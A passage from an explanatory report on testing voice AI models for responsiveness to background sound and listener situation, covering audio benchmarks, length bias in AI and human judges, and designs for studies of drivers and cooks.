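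*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 452 conversations recorded by 47 people. In 42 of them, the model needs information that is in the audio but not in the words, such as the sound of heavy rain at the start of a conversation that ends with a request for an outfit. The share of requirements that models met was 36.5% lower in relative terms in these conversations than in those where the user had said the relevant fact aloud.

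The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65% of the conversations. On the spring 2026 version of Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has the highest score among newer models that reply in speech, at 36.06%. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* puts GPT-Realtime-2 13.8% above GPT-Realtime-1.5 on the same benchmark. These newer figures don't separate out the 42 tasks that depend on sound.

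Models can pass some of those tasks without hearing anything. On 67 tasks with sound cues or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro passed 49% with the recordings and 34% with only transcripts. GPT-5, which had only transcripts, passed 36%. Testers should therefore also run any paired test with sound on transcripts alone. If the scores barely change, the words alone reveal the situation.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested speech models in multi-turn conversations. Human raters gave GPT-4o Realtime 89 out of 100 for understanding what people said, 74 for tone of voice and 70 for background sound. When models lost track of a conversation, they typically recovered by giving longer answers, which suits busy users poorly.

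A low score alone doesn't show why a model failed, but two benchmarks suggest ways to find out. *SCENEBench* (2026) tests models on 4,000 clips of speech with a background sound. Models seldom mentioned the sound when asked to describe the clip, but did much better when asked directly what they could hear in the background. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes harmless words that become risky because of who says them or where, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. It distinguishes models that miss the cue, models that detect it but don't act on it, and models that would fail even if the cue were in words. *ParaBridge* (2026) trains speech models to act on such cues. It was tested on *VoxSafeBench*, where the model largely ignored the cues without this training.

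The same steps would work for the tyre question. If a model gives its long answer despite engine noise in the background, the tester can ask it to identify the sounds, then repeat the question with "I'm driving" added. A model that can't identify the engine needs to be better at recognizing sounds. If it identifies the engine but still talks for a minute, it needs training or instructions on how to adjust its answer.

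The method in *DEAF* (2026) is a good start for making sound decoys. It mixes speech about one place with noise from another, such as talk about a kitchen over traffic. Some of these mixtures are ambiguous, since a person discussing a recipe in traffic may be driving. The speech should be recorded by people, because models that answered in text did 7.5% better on *Audio MultiChallenge* when synthetic speech replaced the human recordings.

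Most of these benchmarks don't score length separately, and none appears to score what comes first in a spoken reply, as HealthBench does for written answers about emergencies. The exception on length is *EVA-Bench*, in which an AI judge rates whether each turn is short enough to follow by ear. The judge agreed with human raters as well as they agreed with each other. But it applies the same standard to every simulated caller, whether the call is about flights, staff benefits or computer problems. *EVA-Bench* adds coffee-shop noise to test whether the agent still works, not whether it says less.

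Other work on how voice models respond to sound has the same gap. *TASTE2*, a September 2026 report on a voice model, measures whether the model changes its style on command but leaves unprompted adaptation to future work. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives a shorter answer to someone in a noisy kitchen would have to build the test.

### What automatic graders get wrong

A test with 100 questions, each in four versions and run five times, produces 2,000 answers, so an AI model will probably do much of the marking. AI judges can favour longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model tested as a judge preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equally.

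Newer text judges vary in how much they favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used one scoring rubric and one way of varying length, and warns against generalising. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, clearly favoured padded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A developer can check a particular judge in an afternoon by padding good short answers with filler and counting how often the judge prefers the padded versions.

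People show the same preference when they aren't busy. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had users of a chat platform compare replies from two voice models during their own conversations. The users preferred longer answers even when both replies were spoken. But they also saw a transcript beside the audio and had to hear only three seconds of each reply before voting, so some may have judged length from the text.

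Removing the bias doesn't fully solve the problem. When the shorter answer in *Judging the Judges* really was incomplete, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. That preference is correct for a reader, but the first part of a layered answer is incomplete on purpose. The judge therefore needs the user's situation as input, and the tester has to check that this information affects its choice. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a suitable check for tone of voice, in which a judge gets the same sentence in two emotional tones, with two possible replies, and the right choice depends on the tone. For the tyre question, the judge could compare the same two answers once for a driver and once for a learner at a desk. If it picks the same answer both times, its choice doesn't depend on the situation.

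Asking an AI judge narrow questions is safer than asking which reply it prefers overall. On *Audio MultiChallenge*, the judge answered yes-or-no questions about each reply and agreed closely with human markers. Even so, models with longer answers met more of the requirements, and the relationship was nearly linear. The researchers looked for signs that the leading models were winning by padding and found none, but a longer answer has more chances to include what a checklist asks for. As in training, a program can measure length, leaving the judge to answer questions such as "Does this tell the driver to slow down gently?"

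Transcripts cause a different problem because they leave out tone, pauses, speed and delay. *WavReward* (2025) gives the example of a tired user who comes home and hears a reply in a cheerful, mocking tone, which a judge that reads only text can't detect. A 40-word reply takes 16 seconds at 150 words a minute and 12 seconds at 200, and a driver may be able to follow only the slower one. One system in *EVA-Bench* took more than seven seconds on average to start replying, which a transcript wouldn't show. Length should therefore be the time from the end of the question to the end of the answer, measured from the recording.

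Human listeners also notice things that automatic judges miss. In *EchoMind*, the AI judge gave GPT-4o-Audio's replies 4.74 out of 5 for how natural they were, while people gave them 3.73, mainly because they found the replies too long and formally structured. The AI and human scores were much closer for the other two models that people rated.

### When the listeners have to be busy

The paired test shows whether a model follows the tester's rule, but not whether the rule is good, because nobody in the test is driving or cooking. Simulated users don't solve this, since they don't miss a sentence when a lorry pulls out. The paired test is enough for checking a new prompt or model version. Choosing the 15-second limit, deciding where to pause, or claiming that short answers make driving safer requires testing people while they do another task.

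A minimal study would give the same people two versions of the same information while they work, a long answer and a layered one, with a different question each time. It would measure four things:

- how well they do the main task, such as missed signals on the detection response task for drivers or mistakes in the recipe for cooks
- whether they carry out or can repeat the critical step
- how long the whole exchange takes, including follow-up questions
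- whether they know afterwards that there was more to hear

A test needs to measure performance on the main task over a fixed period, such as the two minutes after the question. In the Gemini Live study, the rate of missed signals didn't depend on the length of the conversation, so comparing rates only during the answers could make a long answer look as safe as a short one. A fixed period also includes any extra questions that a short answer may prompt.

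Some outcomes are too rare to measure well in a small study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in failed lane changes as small as the one in the calendar-entry experiment, a study would need roughly 1,000 lane changes with each version, nearly six times as many as the researchers had. Detecting the difference in recall would take about 400. These figures don't account for the added precision of testing the same drivers on both versions, but they suggest that a small study should rely on recall and missed signals, and that only much larger studies should try to measure crashes.

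Driving studies need a simulator or a closed track, at least until results from simpler tests look safe. A kitchen study could run first, because it needs only a recipe, a speaker and a dozen or two volunteers, and forgotten ingredients are easy to count. It would show whether people with busy hands do better with a 15-second answer than with a full one.
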